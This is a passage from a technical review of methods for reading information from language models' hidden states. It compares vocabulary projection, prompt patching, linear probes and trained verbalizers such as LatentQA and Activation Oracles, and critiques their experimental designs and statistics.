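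Rank 1,000 is still within the top 2% of the vocabulary. The answer scores higher than most other tokens, which may be enough if the researcher only wants to know whether "musician" scores higher than "actor" and "politician". Geva and colleagues did not test such short lists, so their results don't show how well the projection works as a classifier.

### Predicting the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the projection on the task that suits it best, estimating the model's next token from an intermediate state. They used LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, with 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large collection of training text for language models. Each sample ended at a random point. They fitted the maps for their version of the tuned lens on 10,000 samples and tested all the methods on the other 2,000.

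They compared the plain projection and the tuned lens with the token identity Patchscope, a form of prompt patching that needs no training. Its target prompt is a series of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which encourages the model to repeat what it is given. They inserted the saved state at the end of the prompt, at the layer it came from, and let the remaining layers run.

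One of their two measures, precision@1, is the share of samples where the method's top token matches the top token of the model's real output. The other, surprisal, measures how far off a wrong guess is. If $\tilde t$ is the method's top token and $p^{L}$ is the model's real output distribution, surprisal is

$$-\log p^{L}(\tilde t)$$

Suppose the model gives "was" a probability of 0.4 and "is" a probability of 0.3. A method that returns "is" scores zero on precision, but its surprisal is only about 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the correct token, "was". A method that returns "trumpet" would have a much higher surprisal.

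From layer 10 upwards, the patch beat both lenses in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. All the methods did worse below layer 10, where the patch did about as well as the plain projection and the tuned lens did slightly better than both, possibly because of its training.

The patch's advantage probably comes partly from running the later layers, which both lenses skip, but the prompt also mattered. In LLaMA2, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried a prompt with only padding before the insertion point, and it was less effective overall than the repetition prompt. The choice of random tokens in the repetition prompt made little difference, especially in the upper layers.

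These tests score a method on the model's next word rather than on attributes, so a method that returned "musician" where the model would continue with "was" would count as wrong. Still, if a projection from the middle layers can miss the word the model is about to produce, the absence of "musician" from that projection is poor evidence that the hidden state lacks that information.

### Reading whole names

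Morand and colleagues extend the projection to multi-token answers with a method they call the Entity Lens. They feed the model the hidden state at a name's last token in place of an input embedding, followed by a learned vector that prompts it to write out the name. They train one vector per layer on the CoNLL-2003 names and leave the model's weights unchanged. The Entity Lens therefore isn't training-free, although it has very few parameters.

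Without the original sentence, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the test names exactly, and the middle layers worked best. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new vectors to recover random sequences of three tokens, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of these. They conclude that language models have a specific mechanism for representing entities.

Some of this recovery may be guessing, because the state passes through the entire model again and the model can complete a familiar name from a small clue. In Phi-2, the embedding of a name's last token, which contains nothing about the earlier tokens, recovered 33% of the names. Some of these were single-token names and the rest must have been guesses. A name's frequency in the Pile also predicted success better than its length did. So 33% is probably the fair baseline for Phi-2's best result of 64%, and the layers' processing of the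 name accounts for the difference.

The lens sometimes failed by producing a related entity, such as "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini" (both Italians from football) or "Changsha" for "Wenchang" (both Chinese cities). In these cases the state seems to have kept some attributes of the entity while losing its identity, though the examples come from a short list and nobody counted how often this happens. The lens also turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", which was counted as an error although it is the newer name for the same city.

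Morand and colleagues also tested whether they could recover an attribute of an entity rather than its name. They used the relations dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, keeping only the facts the model could already complete. They trained a linear map on 50 landmarks to predict the hidden state for a landmark's country from the hidden state for the landmark, then used the Entity Lens to generate the country's name. This gave the exact name for 74% of the landmarks in the test set, a stricter criterion than the first-token check of Hernandez and colleagues. But the result depends mostly on a map fitted to labelled pairs, so it is little evidence of what a projection can recover by itself.

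In the same experiment, averaging the states of all the tokens in a name made names easier to recover but countries harder. Passing the state through an extra trained layer to clean it up had the same effect. A readout tuned to identify an entity can apparently discard some of the other information the state holds about it.

### Subtracting one state from another

Tuomi's contrastive projection deals with the next-word problem and stays training-free. The researcher runs two closely matched prompts, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and projects the difference:

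$$\Delta = W_U\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

Subtracting the second state from the first cancels whatever they share, including a shared prediction of the next word. The highest scores in $\Delta$ belong to the first prompt and the lowest to the second. Tuomi leaves out the final normalisation and reports that, for differences, this keeps the top five tokens and reorders only the lower ranks. Leaving it out would be risky for a single state.

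For the two prompts about Japan, the difference at "Japan" gives place words such as "location" and "city" on the capital side, and words such as "currencies" and "denomination" on the other. These words indicate the relation in the question but not yet the answer. One token later, at "is", the capital side gives "Tokyo", but also "London", "Paris" and "Beijing".

To use this on Miles Davis, a researcher would have to choose someone to subtract. Subtracting an actor might leave words about music, but subtracting John Coltrane would cancel most of them because both men were jazz musicians. The result would change even though the state for Miles Davis stayed the same. Tuomi acknowledges this dependence and recommends averaging over several comparisons that differ from the target in the same intended way.

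Tuomi comes closest to testing facts about entities by comparing real and invented people. One test takes "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and subtracts the same kind of sentence about a fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche. At layer 28 of Phi-2, the difference gives "Tesla", "alternating" and "electric", while the fictional side gives only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". The two names differ in length by seven tokens, which could distort the subtraction, so Tuomi repeated the test with an invented name of matching length and got the same pattern.

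These readings come from the end of the prompt, where attention could already have extracted facts from the name, so they aren't readings of the entity state. Some of the content may also come from the prompt. For example, Mount Everest gives "Nepal", "Tibet" and "Himalaya", but the prompt describes it as the tallest peak in the Himalayas. Mount Cook in New Zealand gives "volcano", which is wrong. Tuomi chose the most illustrative examples from several hundred readings, and there is no accuracy figure for a set of known attributes.

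The top tokens also vary with a model's random starting weights. Tuomi read four contrasts, such as French against Japanese, in five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their starting weights. The top ten tokens overlapped by just 0.08 on average, where 1 would mean identical lists. Yet in all 20 combinations of copy and contrast, the difference raised the scores of words chosen in advance for the right side above those for the opposite side. This suggests reading occupations by comparing the scores of fixed candidates rather than looking for "musician" among the top tokens.

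Finally, a word can be missing because its share of the state is too small. Tuomi measures the share of a token $t$ as $\cos^2$ of the angle between the projected vector and the token's row in the output matrix. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ numbers in the state, the threshold for standing out from chance is

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

For Phi-2, which has 51,200 tokens and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, this threshold is 0.89%. A random direction would have a share of about 0.04% with any one token, but by chance it will have a much higher share with some of the 51,200. The ranking doesn't apply the threshold, and it favours tokens with long rows. In Tuomi's comparison of "hot dog" with "cold dog", "fried" ranked first at "dog" in layer 5 with a share of 0.6%, which is below the threshold.

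At "dog", the highest-ranked food word was 17th in Pythia-1.4B and 60th in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging over five comparison phrases raised these ranks to 3rd and 20th. Tuomi then trained a linear probe on nouns for food and animals and applied it to the same position. In all three models, the probe classified "hot dog" as food and "cold dog" as an animal with near certainty. The test covers only two phrases per model and no facts about entities, but it is a clear case of a probe reading a distinction from a hidden state that projection mostly misses, even with a well-chosen contrast.

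## Does prompt patching beat a trained probe?

In Tuomi's "hot dog" test, a probe beat vocabulary projection, but the test covered only two phrases per model and no facts about entities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared a probe with prompt patching more broadly, on the same hidden states. The unweighted average over their twelve relations is 55.5% for patching and 38.0% for the probe, although patching used no training data. Some of that gap comes from how they scored the two methods, and some from relations on which a probe had little chance of doing well.

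### The experiment

To read the currency of the United States from GPT-J, for example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues saved the model's hidden states at "States" in passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They patched each state into the prompt "The official currency of x" and looked for "dollar" in the next 20 tokens.

Each relation had one such prompt, with no solved examples. The placeholder always came last, so GPT-J computed the first new token directly from the patched position.

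The researchers trained a separate logistic regression probe for each relation and layer, and counted a prediction as correct if the probe gave the correct object the highest probability. They used three-fold cross-validation because six of the twelve relations had fewer than 40 datapoints. Each probe for those six relations had at most 26 training examples, while a GPT-J hidden state has 4,096 dimensions.

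The two methods also need very different amounts of compute. The country currency relation had 83 passages, and prompt patching takes 65,072 generations to try every pair of source and target layers on them. The probes for the same relation need 84 small training runs, one for each combination of layer and fold.

The choice of facts also matters. The researchers kept only facts that GPT-J states when given the patching prompt with the subject's name in place of "x", so a patch that carried over everything the name supplies would score 100%.

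Patching scored 51% on currency, so at a typical source layer it missed about half of the answers that the model would have produced from the plain text. The filter also helps patching slightly, because it removes facts for which the prompt is badly worded, while no similar step removes facts that are hard to predict with a probe.

### Results on twelve relations

The table gives accuracy in per cent, as the mean ± standard deviation across source layers.

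| Relation | Probe | Patching | Patching minus probe | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit inside colour | 37.4 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 18.7 | +0.6 | Neither |
| Fruit outside colour | 35.5 ± 3.1 | 71.0 ± 13.3 | +35.5 | Patching |
| Object superclass | 65.6 ± 10.5 | 54.8 ± 11.3 | −10.8 | Probe |
| Substance phase | 73.8 ± 3.7 | 91.9 ± 1.7 | +18.1 | Patching |
| Task done by tool | 10.1 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 13.2 | +38.0 | Patching |
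| Company CEO | 5.0 ± 2.6 | 47.8 ± 13.9 | +42.8 | Patching |
| Country currency | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 51.0 ± 8.9 | +33.3 | Patching |
| Food from country | 5.1 ± 3.7 | 63.8 ± 11.3 | +58.7 | Patching |
| Position in sport | 75.9 ± 9.1 | 72.2 ± 7.2 | −3.7 | Neither |
| Professional sport | 53.8 ± 10.3 | 46.3 ± 14.2 | −7.5 | Neither |
| Product by company | 58.9 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 10.7 | +4.3 | Neither |
| Star constellation | 17.5 ± 5.3 | 18.4 ± 5.1 | +0.9 | Neither |

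Patching did significantly better on six relations and significantly worse on one. The other five showed no significant difference.

Patching beats the probe by the most where the probe barely works. On food, company CEOs, tools and currencies, the probe scored between 5% and 18%, and patching scored 33 to 59 points higher. On the five relations where the probe was right more than half the time, patching did better on one, worse on one and the same on three. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how badly a probe does with few examples and many possible answers than of which method reads a state better when the probe has enough data to learn the task.

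The twelve relations do not include a person's occupation. The closest are an athlete's sport and playing position, which also sort people into a few categories. The probe scored higher on both, though the differences were not significant.

In a post on Google's research blog, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote that patching "significantly outperforms other techniques" at this task. They illustrated the claim with plots for tools and currencies, two of the relations where the probe did worst. The table supports a weaker claim, that patching did better on half of the relations and about equally well on most of the rest.

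### Early layers and late layers

Averages over 28 layers hide a consistent difference between early and later layers. Patching beat the probe in the early layers, matched or beat it in the middle ones, and fell behind almost only in later ones. In the interactive plots that Hussein and colleagues published for eight of the relations, patching was ahead in early layers on seven, and the probe was ahead in some later layers on four.

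Hernandez and colleagues suspected that late layers discard facts about the entity to make room for predicting the next word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give a similar explanation for why patching works less well at late layers, but they think the attribute may still be in the state, in a form the patched model can't easily use. They suggest that a more flexible mapping between source and target might recover it, though they did not test this.

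The probe's advantage at late layers gives this explanation some support. If those layers had erased an athlete's sport, the probe should fail there along with patching. Where the probe does better, the information must still be present, in directions that a classifier can learn from labels but that the model's own layers don't use in this unusual setting.

Patching's lead in the early layers is harder to interpret. When a name is a single token, such as "France", its state after layer 1 is close to the token's embedding. Inserting that state at layer 1 of "The official currency of x" is therefore almost the same as typing "France" into the prompt, and GPT-J still has 27 layers to work out the answer as usual. The filter keeps only cases that GPT-J answers correctly when it reads the name in text. A high score here shows that the state identifies France and that GPT-J's later layers can supply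 the euro.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that successful patching from an early layer doesn't mean the state explicitly encodes the attribute. A linear probe has no later layers to draw on, so it fails in an early layer unless the state already separates countries by currency. The two scores therefore measure different things in those layers.

Across all combinations of source and target layer, patching succeeded most often when both layers were in the early or middle part of the network, and less often when either was late. For late target layers, the likely cause is placeholder contamination.

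### Seven relations where the probe scored zero

The probe's accuracy was 0% in every layer on all seven additional relations in the appendix. Patching scored 67.8% on a country's largest city, 63.0% on tasks done by a person, and 61.6% on capital cities. It scored 41.7% on a superhero's archnemesis, 28.3% on the person behind a superhero, 25.3% on a person's father, and 13.6% on work locations. Counting these relations would raise patching's wins from 6 out of 12 to 13 out of 19.

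The main comparison rightly leaves these relations out. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the probe's complete failures to a lack of training examples, but more examples of the same kind would hardly help for most of them, because nearly every subject has a different answer.

These zeros also suggest that the researchers kept all the passages about a subject in the same fold. The paper describes three-fold cross-validation but does not specify whether they did this, and there were up to five passages per subject. If passages about France had been in both the training and test data, the probe could have learned to connect states for "France" with "Paris". Those states are similar across passages, so the probe should then have scored well above zero on capitals.

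An accuracy of zero in every layer suggests that no test subject appeared in the probe's training data. The 5.0% accuracy on company CEOs also suggests this, since a probe trained on another passage mentioning the same company would have done much better. The evidence is weaker for work locations and for tasks done by a person, where several subjects could share an answer and very small samples may explain the zeros.

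If this is right, memorised names did not inflate the probe's scores in the main table, and the scores fairly reflect its accuracy on unfamiliar entities. But something other than the hidden states also limits them. The currency probe shows signs of this. It did about equally badly on every layer, with accuracy varying by only 2.2 points, whereas the probes for sports and object categories varied by 9 to 11 points. The currency probe is probably limited by its labels.

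### One hit in 28 tries

Patching had 28 attempts at each saved state and needed only one to succeed, while the probe had a single attempt. Hussein and colleagues confirm this any-layer rule in a footnote and add that they averaged over five source prompts per example to make the estimate more robust. Averaging makes the score less noisy, but it doesn't remove the advantage of 28 attempts.

Suppose a patch has a probability $p$ of producing the right word by luck, with no help from the state. With 28 independent tries, the probability of at least one lucky hit is

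$$1 - (1 - p)^{28}$$

For $p = 0.05$, this is 76%, and for $p = 0.01$ it is still about 25%. A readout that is nearly useless at any single target layer could therefore look quite good under this rule.

The 28 tries aren't independent, so 76% is far too high an estimate of the effect. They all use the same saved state and the same prompt. Moving the insertion point from layer 8 to layer 9 skips only one more layer of computation at that position, and the two continuations will often be identical or nearly so. Successes also cluster in the maps of source and target layers. If the 28 tries were equivalent to four independent tries, a 5% chance would grow to 18.5%. If all 28 continuations were the same, it would stay at 5%. The true figure is between 5% and 76%, and it surely varies from one relation to another.

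Extra tries help more when there are fewer plausible answers. Random guessing would almost never produce the name of a particular company's chief executive, even in 28 tries, so luck can't explain 47.8% on CEOs. Substance phase presumably has only three answers (solid, liquid and gas), so a random guess is right a third of the time, and four independent guesses would include the right answer 80% of the time.

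The length of the output adds to the problem, because a continuation that mentions both liquid and gas is correct for water and for oxygen. Patching scored 91.9% on this relation with a spread of 1.7 points across source layers, while on most other relations its accuracy varied by 7 to 19 points. Every layer's state may make the phase of a substance easy to work out, but chance matches would also produce a score that hardly depends on which state is patched in. Patching in the state of an unrelated substance would help distinguish these explanations, as would running the same prompt with no substance in it.

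A researcher could give the probe the same advantage by counting it as correct whenever the right class is among its 28 highest-ranked. This would be meaningless for currencies, which have only 14 classes.

The rule makes some sense if the aim is to find out whether any route through the model leads from the state to the answer. A single success on a rare name is then good evidence, whichever target layer produced it. The rule doesn't help someone who wants to learn an unknown fact, because they have 28 continuations, possibly with several different currencies in them, and can't tell which is right. They can expect only the accuracy of a fixed procedure, such as using one target layer chosen on other entities or taking the most common answer. Li and colleagues found that patching with a single pair of layers scored lower on all six relations they tested in a newer model.

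### What the significance tests measure

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two methods with a paired t-test for each relation. Because they ran twelve tests, they divided the usual 5% threshold by twelve (the Bonferroni correction), which gives about 0.004. All six of patching's wins have p-values under 0.00001. Such small values are surprising for relations with a few dozen subjects.

This is because the test treats layers as the samples. The appendix describes accuracies calculated per layer "in a 40-layer model", and the test checks whether the methods differ consistently across layers. GPT-J has only 28 layers, but Vicuna 13B, another model in the paper, has 40.

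The published statistics make it possible to check which number the researchers used. Where the probe always scored zero, the difference between the methods is just patching's accuracy, so the t-statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation} / \sqrt{n}}$$

For a country's largest city, the mean is 67.78, the standard deviation is 11.47 and $t$ is 30.427, which implies a sample size $n$ of about 26.5. The other six relations with a zero score give the same value. This is close to one sample for each of GPT-J's 28 layers and far below 40, so the reference to a 40-layer model is probably a mistake.

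The t-test assumes that the accuracy differences at different layers are independent, but they aren't. Each layer makes a limited change to the state it receives, and every layer is tested on the same passages about the same subjects. If patching happens to do well on these countries at layer 10, it will probably do well on them at layer 11 too. The tiny p-values therefore show that patching's lead holds across GPT-J's layers for this set of examples, but not how likely it is to hold for other countries.

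For country currency, the result of a test on countries can be estimated roughly. The 83 passages include at most five per country, so they cover at least 17 countries, out of 30 in the full dataset for this relation. With 17 countries, 51% is about nine correct for patching, and 17.7% is about three for the probe. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues use for their comparisons, counts only the examples where exactly one method is right. In the best case for patching, there are six such countries, and patching is right on all of them. The two-sided p-value is then $2 \times 0.5^6$, or about 0.03, which is above the corrected threshold.

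With all 30 countries, patching would win on about ten and lose on none, giving a p-value of about 0.002, which passes the significance threshold. So the 33-point gap is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than "p < 0.00001" suggests. For smaller gaps, such as the probe's 10.8-point lead on object categories, the outcome could easily depend on which objects were in the sample.

The two versions of the results also differ slightly. For object superclass, the main table has 65.6% for the probe and 54.8% for patching, while the appendix has 68.9% and 55.7%. The probe is significantly more accurate in both. For star constellations, the appendix gives a t-statistic of −2.98. The negative sign means the probe did better, but the mean accuracies beside it are 17.5% for the probe and 18.4% for patching, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The p-value of 0.006 is above the corrected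 threshold in any case, so the relation still counts as a draw.

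## Do the results hold on newer models and under stricter scoring?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared patching with a probe on GPT-J, a model from 2021, and gave patching 28 attempts at each hidden state. Two later papers repeated the patching half of that experiment on newer models, using six of the original twelve relations. In both papers, patching had a lower average than on GPT-J, and in one it fell to about 10% when limited to a single attempt. Neither paper trained a new probe on these relations, so they don't show whether patching still beats a probe on newer models.

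### Six relations on Llama 3.1 and Ministral

Li and colleagues used two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Each model decoded its own hidden states. The passages came from Ghandeharioun and colleagues' published code, with 36 to 1,344 passages per relation.

For patching, they kept the original experiment's any-layer rule and 20-token limit, so Llama, which has 32 layers, got 32 attempts at each hidden state. They also tested a trained verbalizer, a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states. It received the states of every token in the passage at once and gave one answer. For the input-only baseline, the ordinary model read the text of the passage followed by the question, without any hidden states.

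The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures for patching and the verbalizer are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

| Relation | Passages | Llama: patching | Llama: verbalizer | Llama: input only | Ministral: patching | Ministral: verbalizer | Ministral: input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 128 | 31 | 79 | 82 | 14 | 77 | 85 |
| Food from country | 36 | 21 | 45 | 58 | 1 | 48 | 45 |
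| Position in sport | 1,344 | 41 | 66 | 59 | 22 | 59 | 57 |
| Professional sport | 1,088 | 73 | 84 | 76 | 61 | 78 | 83 |
| Product by company | 864 | 32 | 67 | 67 | 47 | 67 | 68 |
| Star constellation | 176 | 28 | 41 | 43 | 15 | 39 | 67 |
| Average | | 38 | 64 | 64 | 27 | 61 | 68 |

On GPT-J, patching averaged 52.5% on the same six relations. The two experiments used different passages and source layers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The choice of layers probably helped patching in the newer experiment, because Li and colleagues got worse results in early tests when they averaged over all source layers.

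The patching scores for Llama are also less stable than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues originally ran the layer combinations in parallel on separate GPUs. When they ran the released code one combination after another, the average rose from 38% to 49%, which they attribute to non-determinism. The order of operations on a GPU can slightly alter the arithmetic, and this can sometimes change a generated word. But random changes should raise some scores and lower others, and all six relations rose, by 6 to 14 points, which looks more like a systematic difference between the two runs. Even at 49%, patching would be well behind the input-only baseline on average, although it would lead on professional sport, with 86% against 76%.

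The significance tests seem to share a weakness with those of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, because they probably count each passage once for every source layer. Li and colleagues mark the verbalizer's 45% on food as significantly different from the baseline's 58%, but that gap is only about five of the 36 passages. Counting each passage once would give a p-value of at least about 0.06, before any correction for multiple tests.

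### What the input-only baseline can show

Li and colleagues conclude from the baseline that these six relations do not require privileged knowledge, meaning information available from a model's hidden states but not from its inputs and outputs. Their evidence supports this, because a model without access to hidden states does as well as the verbalizer on Llama and better on Ministral. A high score on these relations therefore can't show that a method read the attribute from the hidden state.

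Some of the passages nearly reveal the answer. One reads "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the answer is Spain. Another is about a battalion that conceded Pho Lai to the VPA, the Vietnamese army. It is presumably in the food relation because "Pho" is also the name of a dish, and the answer is Vietnam either way.

The verbalizer must still use the hidden states, because it receives the question but not the passage and couldn't otherwise know which country the question was about. Its 79% on currencies means that the states identify the country most of the time. The baseline can't show whether the states also contain the currency, because the verbalizer, like a patched model, could supply it from its own weights.

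Expecting a readout to beat this baseline is also odd. Li and colleagues write that patching and the verbalizer should score higher than the baseline if they exploited privileged knowledge. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues built the benchmark from facts that the model already completes correctly from text. If the same model produces the hidden states and decodes them, the baseline measures how often that model answers correctly on its own. Its states can hardly contain many more correct answers than that, so the baseline is roughly an upper bound on a readout's score. A perfect readout of the model's knowledge and a readout that recovered only the subject's name would both match the baseline.

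The verbalizer beat the baseline on Llama by 7 points on playing position and 8 on sport, so the baseline isn't a strict ceiling. The gap might only reflect answer length. Chat models often start with a preamble and don't reach the answer within 20 tokens, which Li and colleagues note counts against a model answering from text. The verbalizer was trained to answer directly.

A better test would use questions that the model being read and the decoding model answer differently. Li and colleagues suggest collecting such questions, then checking whether the decoder changes its answer when it receives the other model's states.

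#### Rebuilding the text from the states

Li and colleagues also tested whether a passage could be rebuilt from its hidden states. They trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its states at layer 15. Given the states of all the tokens, Llama reproduced the benchmark passages almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. An ordinary Llama model then averaged 64% on the questions using these reconstructions, the same as with the original passages. A verbalizer given the state of every token therefore has almost the same information as one given the text.

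A single state contains much less. The best reconstructions from one token's state had a BLEU score of 13. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the year and still mentions a sports ground, but names a different one. Llama still averaged about 30% when it answered from these rough reconstructions, compared with 38% for patching with 32 attempts. Most of the gap comes from athletes and constellations, where patching did much better, while the reconstructions did better on currencies and products.

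These results make the verbalizer's scores hard to compare with those of the other methods. A probe or a patch usually reads one entity state, while the verbalizer can use "Balearic islands" directly.

### One source layer and one target layer

Li and colleagues also scored patching with a single pair of layers. They inserted the state from layer 15 into the model's first layer, which gives one output per passage. They report slightly different numbers for Llama in two places, beside the results for reconstructed text and in a comparison of decoding models.

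| Relation (Llama) | Any target layer, sources 1–15 | One pair of layers, beside the reconstruction results | One pair of layers, in the comparison of decoding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 31 | 11 | 9 |
| Food from country | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| Position in sport | 41 | 8 | 11 |
| Professional sport | 73 | 16 | 22 |
| Product by company | 32 | 7 | 14 |
| Star constellation | 28 | 6 | 4 |
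| Average | 38 | 10 | 12 |

The descriptions of the two experiments list the same model, source layer and target layer. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 7% and 14% of 864 products are about 60 passages apart. Li and colleagues don't explain it, but the order in which they ran the jobs is a plausible cause, given how much it affected the other patching scores. Both versions support the conclusion that patching loses more than two thirds of its average score. On Ministral it fell from 27% to about 9%.

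The verbalizer's score hardly changed, averaging 61% on Llama at source layer 15 alone and 64% over the fifteen layers. The verbalizer always gives one answer per state, so the stricter rule removes no extra attempts. In the comparison of decoding models, the verbalizer's row for Llama repeats the fifteen-layer averages, although the caption describes them as single-layer scores.

The single-layer test is harsher on patching than it needs to be because its pair of layers comes from work on trained verbalizers. In that work, fine-tuning teaches the decoder to accept a state from the middle of the network in its first layer, where an untrained model has never received one. Hussein and colleagues recommended starting with the same layer for source and target. A pair chosen on one set of entities and tested on another might do considerably better than 10%. The fair figure for a fixed procedure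 on Llama probably lies between 10% and the any-layer score.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how patching fails. The passage was "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin," and the prompt asked for the official currency. Patching produced the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. Other wordings of the prompt produced pesos, including those of the Philippines and the Dominican Republic. The output was always fluent and usually about money, but it did not reflect the country in the passage. The position of the patched state may be part of the problem. The paper's diagram of the method takes the state from the last token. If that means the last token of the passage rather than of the name, the state came from the comma after "coin".

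The verbalizer named the same country with all five neutral wordings, but it gave the currency as the New Zealand dollar with only two of them and as the fifty-cent coin with the other three. The coin is in the passage, so the wrong answers look like text recovered from the hidden states. When told in the prompt that the currency must be the shekel, the verbalizer gave that answer.

Across the six relations, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered the verbalizer's accuracy by 4.4 points on average. One rewording of the food question cut performance by up to 60%. Patching's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on average, but it was only about 10% to begin with.

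### How a trained verbalizer works

The verbalizer in these experiments follows the method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) describe in *LatentQA*. They wanted a model that could answer any question about a set of hidden states in ordinary language. The main difficulty is getting training data, because nobody has a large collection of hidden states with correct descriptions.

To solve this, they created states whose contents they already knew. They had OpenAI's o1-preview write an instruction, a user's message and a reply that follows the instruction. In their simplest example, the instruction is to imagine being a pirate and the message asks what colour the sky is. o1-preview also wrote questions and answers about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". This produced 16,732 examples.

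To train on one of them, Pan and colleagues run the target model on the text and save its hidden states after layer 15. They start the decoder as a copy of the target model and give it a row of dummy tokens followed by the question. At the first layer, they replace the dummy tokens' states with the saved ones. They then adjust a small set of added weights to make the decoder more likely to produce the right answer. They chose these two layers by trying 25 combinations. The procedure differs from prompt patching in that it trains the decoder and patches several tokens' states instead of one.

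In many examples, the decoder receives only the hidden states of the user's message. If it also received the instruction's states, it could learn to read the word "pirate" from them. The states of "What color is the sky?" can still reveal the pirate persona, because attention has carried information forward from the instruction.

None of the questions about currencies or athletes appear in the training data. But 8,703 of the training examples, more than half, put information in the model's context followed by a question about it. These examples reward the decoder for reporting information from the context, which may be why it reported the fifty-cent coin.

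#### The probe scores in LatentQA

Pan and colleagues tested their verbalizer on the same six relations with Llama 3 8B. The verbalizer averaged 70%, compared with 32% for patching and 38% for a linear probe. They conclude that a language model reads hidden states better than a linear probe does.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Pan and colleagues never ran the probe on Llama 3. Its six scores are identical to those that Ghandeharioun and colleagues reported for GPT-J in 2024. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their text that they took the scores from that paper, but their table's caption describes all the results as accuracy on Llama 3 8B. The caption also describes the margins of error as 99% confidence intervals, but those beside the probe's scores are standard deviations across GPT-J's layers.

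The 32-point gap is therefore between different models tested on different facts, and between a decoder that reads every token's state and a probe that read one. A new probe on Llama 3 might score above or below 38%, and nothing in the table helps predict which.

Pan and colleagues also ran patching on Llama 3, and their results disagree with those of Li and colleagues in places. For an athlete's sport, patching scored 29% in one paper and 73% in the other, or 86% in the second run. The two models are closely related, and both papers averaged over the first fifteen source layers. Differences in scoring or implementation probably account for most of the disagreement, and they make it hard to say how well patching works on Llama models. The verbalizer's results agree much better. The two papers are within 8 points of each other on every relation except food, where the verbalizer scored 69%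 and 45%.

Reading another model's states was much harder. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's states, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six relations. They say inadequate training may explain the low scores.

Training also beat plain patching on a newer model, though on a different kind of task. Pan and colleagues told Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model, to act as a famous person, then tried to identify that person from the hidden states of the user's messages. The trained verbalizer identified 90% of the people on an easy list of 25 and 80% on a hard list of 25, compared with 24% and 16% for SelfIE, an untrained patching method. The study did not include a probe because a probe requires a list of possible people in advance.

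### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples from more varied tasks. They kept 64,000 examples from LatentQA's data and added 336,000 yes/no questions from seven classification datasets. The other 600,000 examples need no labels, because the decoder receives the states of one or more tokens and predicts the words that came before or after them.

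They also changed how the states enter the decoder. Where Pan and colleagues overwrite the placeholder's state, Karvonen and colleagues add to it. If $h_x$ is the placeholder's own state after the decoder's second layer and $h$ is the saved state, the new state is

$$h_x' = h_x + \lVert h_x \rVert \, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of the saved state but discards its length and any information the length carried, so the decoder always receives an addition of the same size as the placeholder's state. With overwriting at this layer, training made the placeholder's state grow about 100,000-fold before the insertion. Adding the saved state instead fixed this problem.

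The relations dataset of Hernandez and colleagues is one of the seven classification datasets in the training mix. A high score from one of these decoders on currencies or sports would be hard to interpret, because the decoder was trained on such facts. Karvonen and colleagues tested on other material.

On seven held-out classification datasets, including news topics and language identification, the decoders clearly outperformed untrained patching, which was near chance. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained models failed because of the prompt format, not a lack of ability. Their result is therefore good evidence that training makes verbalizers more reliable, but weak evidence about how much an untrained model could read with a better prompt.

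Their factual test is harder because the answer is never in the text. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then ran a prompt that gave only a person's name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The decoder had to name the person's favourite food or sport from the prompt's hidden states. Across three open models, accuracy was about 5% for untrained patching and about 14% for the fully trained decoders. Accuracy reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but decoders trained on different mixtures all scored within error of each other on that model.

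A score of 14% is low given that the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly. However, the models were close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may not encode the facts robustly. A probe could have helped test this, but they couldn't train one because many answers belonged to only three to five people. They also warn that their decoders often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty.

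### Fresh probes and model size

Of these three papers, only the one by Li and colleagues includes a new probe for facts about entities. They trained it on 160 invented people, using Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and it averaged 25% on 40 others. The other two papers include 2025 models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, but their tests on entities compare trained verbalizers with untrained methods. The three papers don't show how a probe trained on real occupations or currencies would compare with patching on a model from 2025 or 2026.

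The models are also small. Li and colleagues kept to eight billion parameters because training takes a lot of compute, and they estimate that their experiments took about 3,000 GPU-hours. The largest model in any of the three papers is Llama 3.3 70B, on which Karvonen and colleagues trained a decoder in about 90 GPU-hours. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when Pan and colleagues tried to identify the famous person that a model was imitating. On the hard list, it was 12% for a Llama model with one billion parameters, 88% with three billion and 92% with eight billion. Each model decoded its own states, so the larger ones had both richer states and a better decoder.

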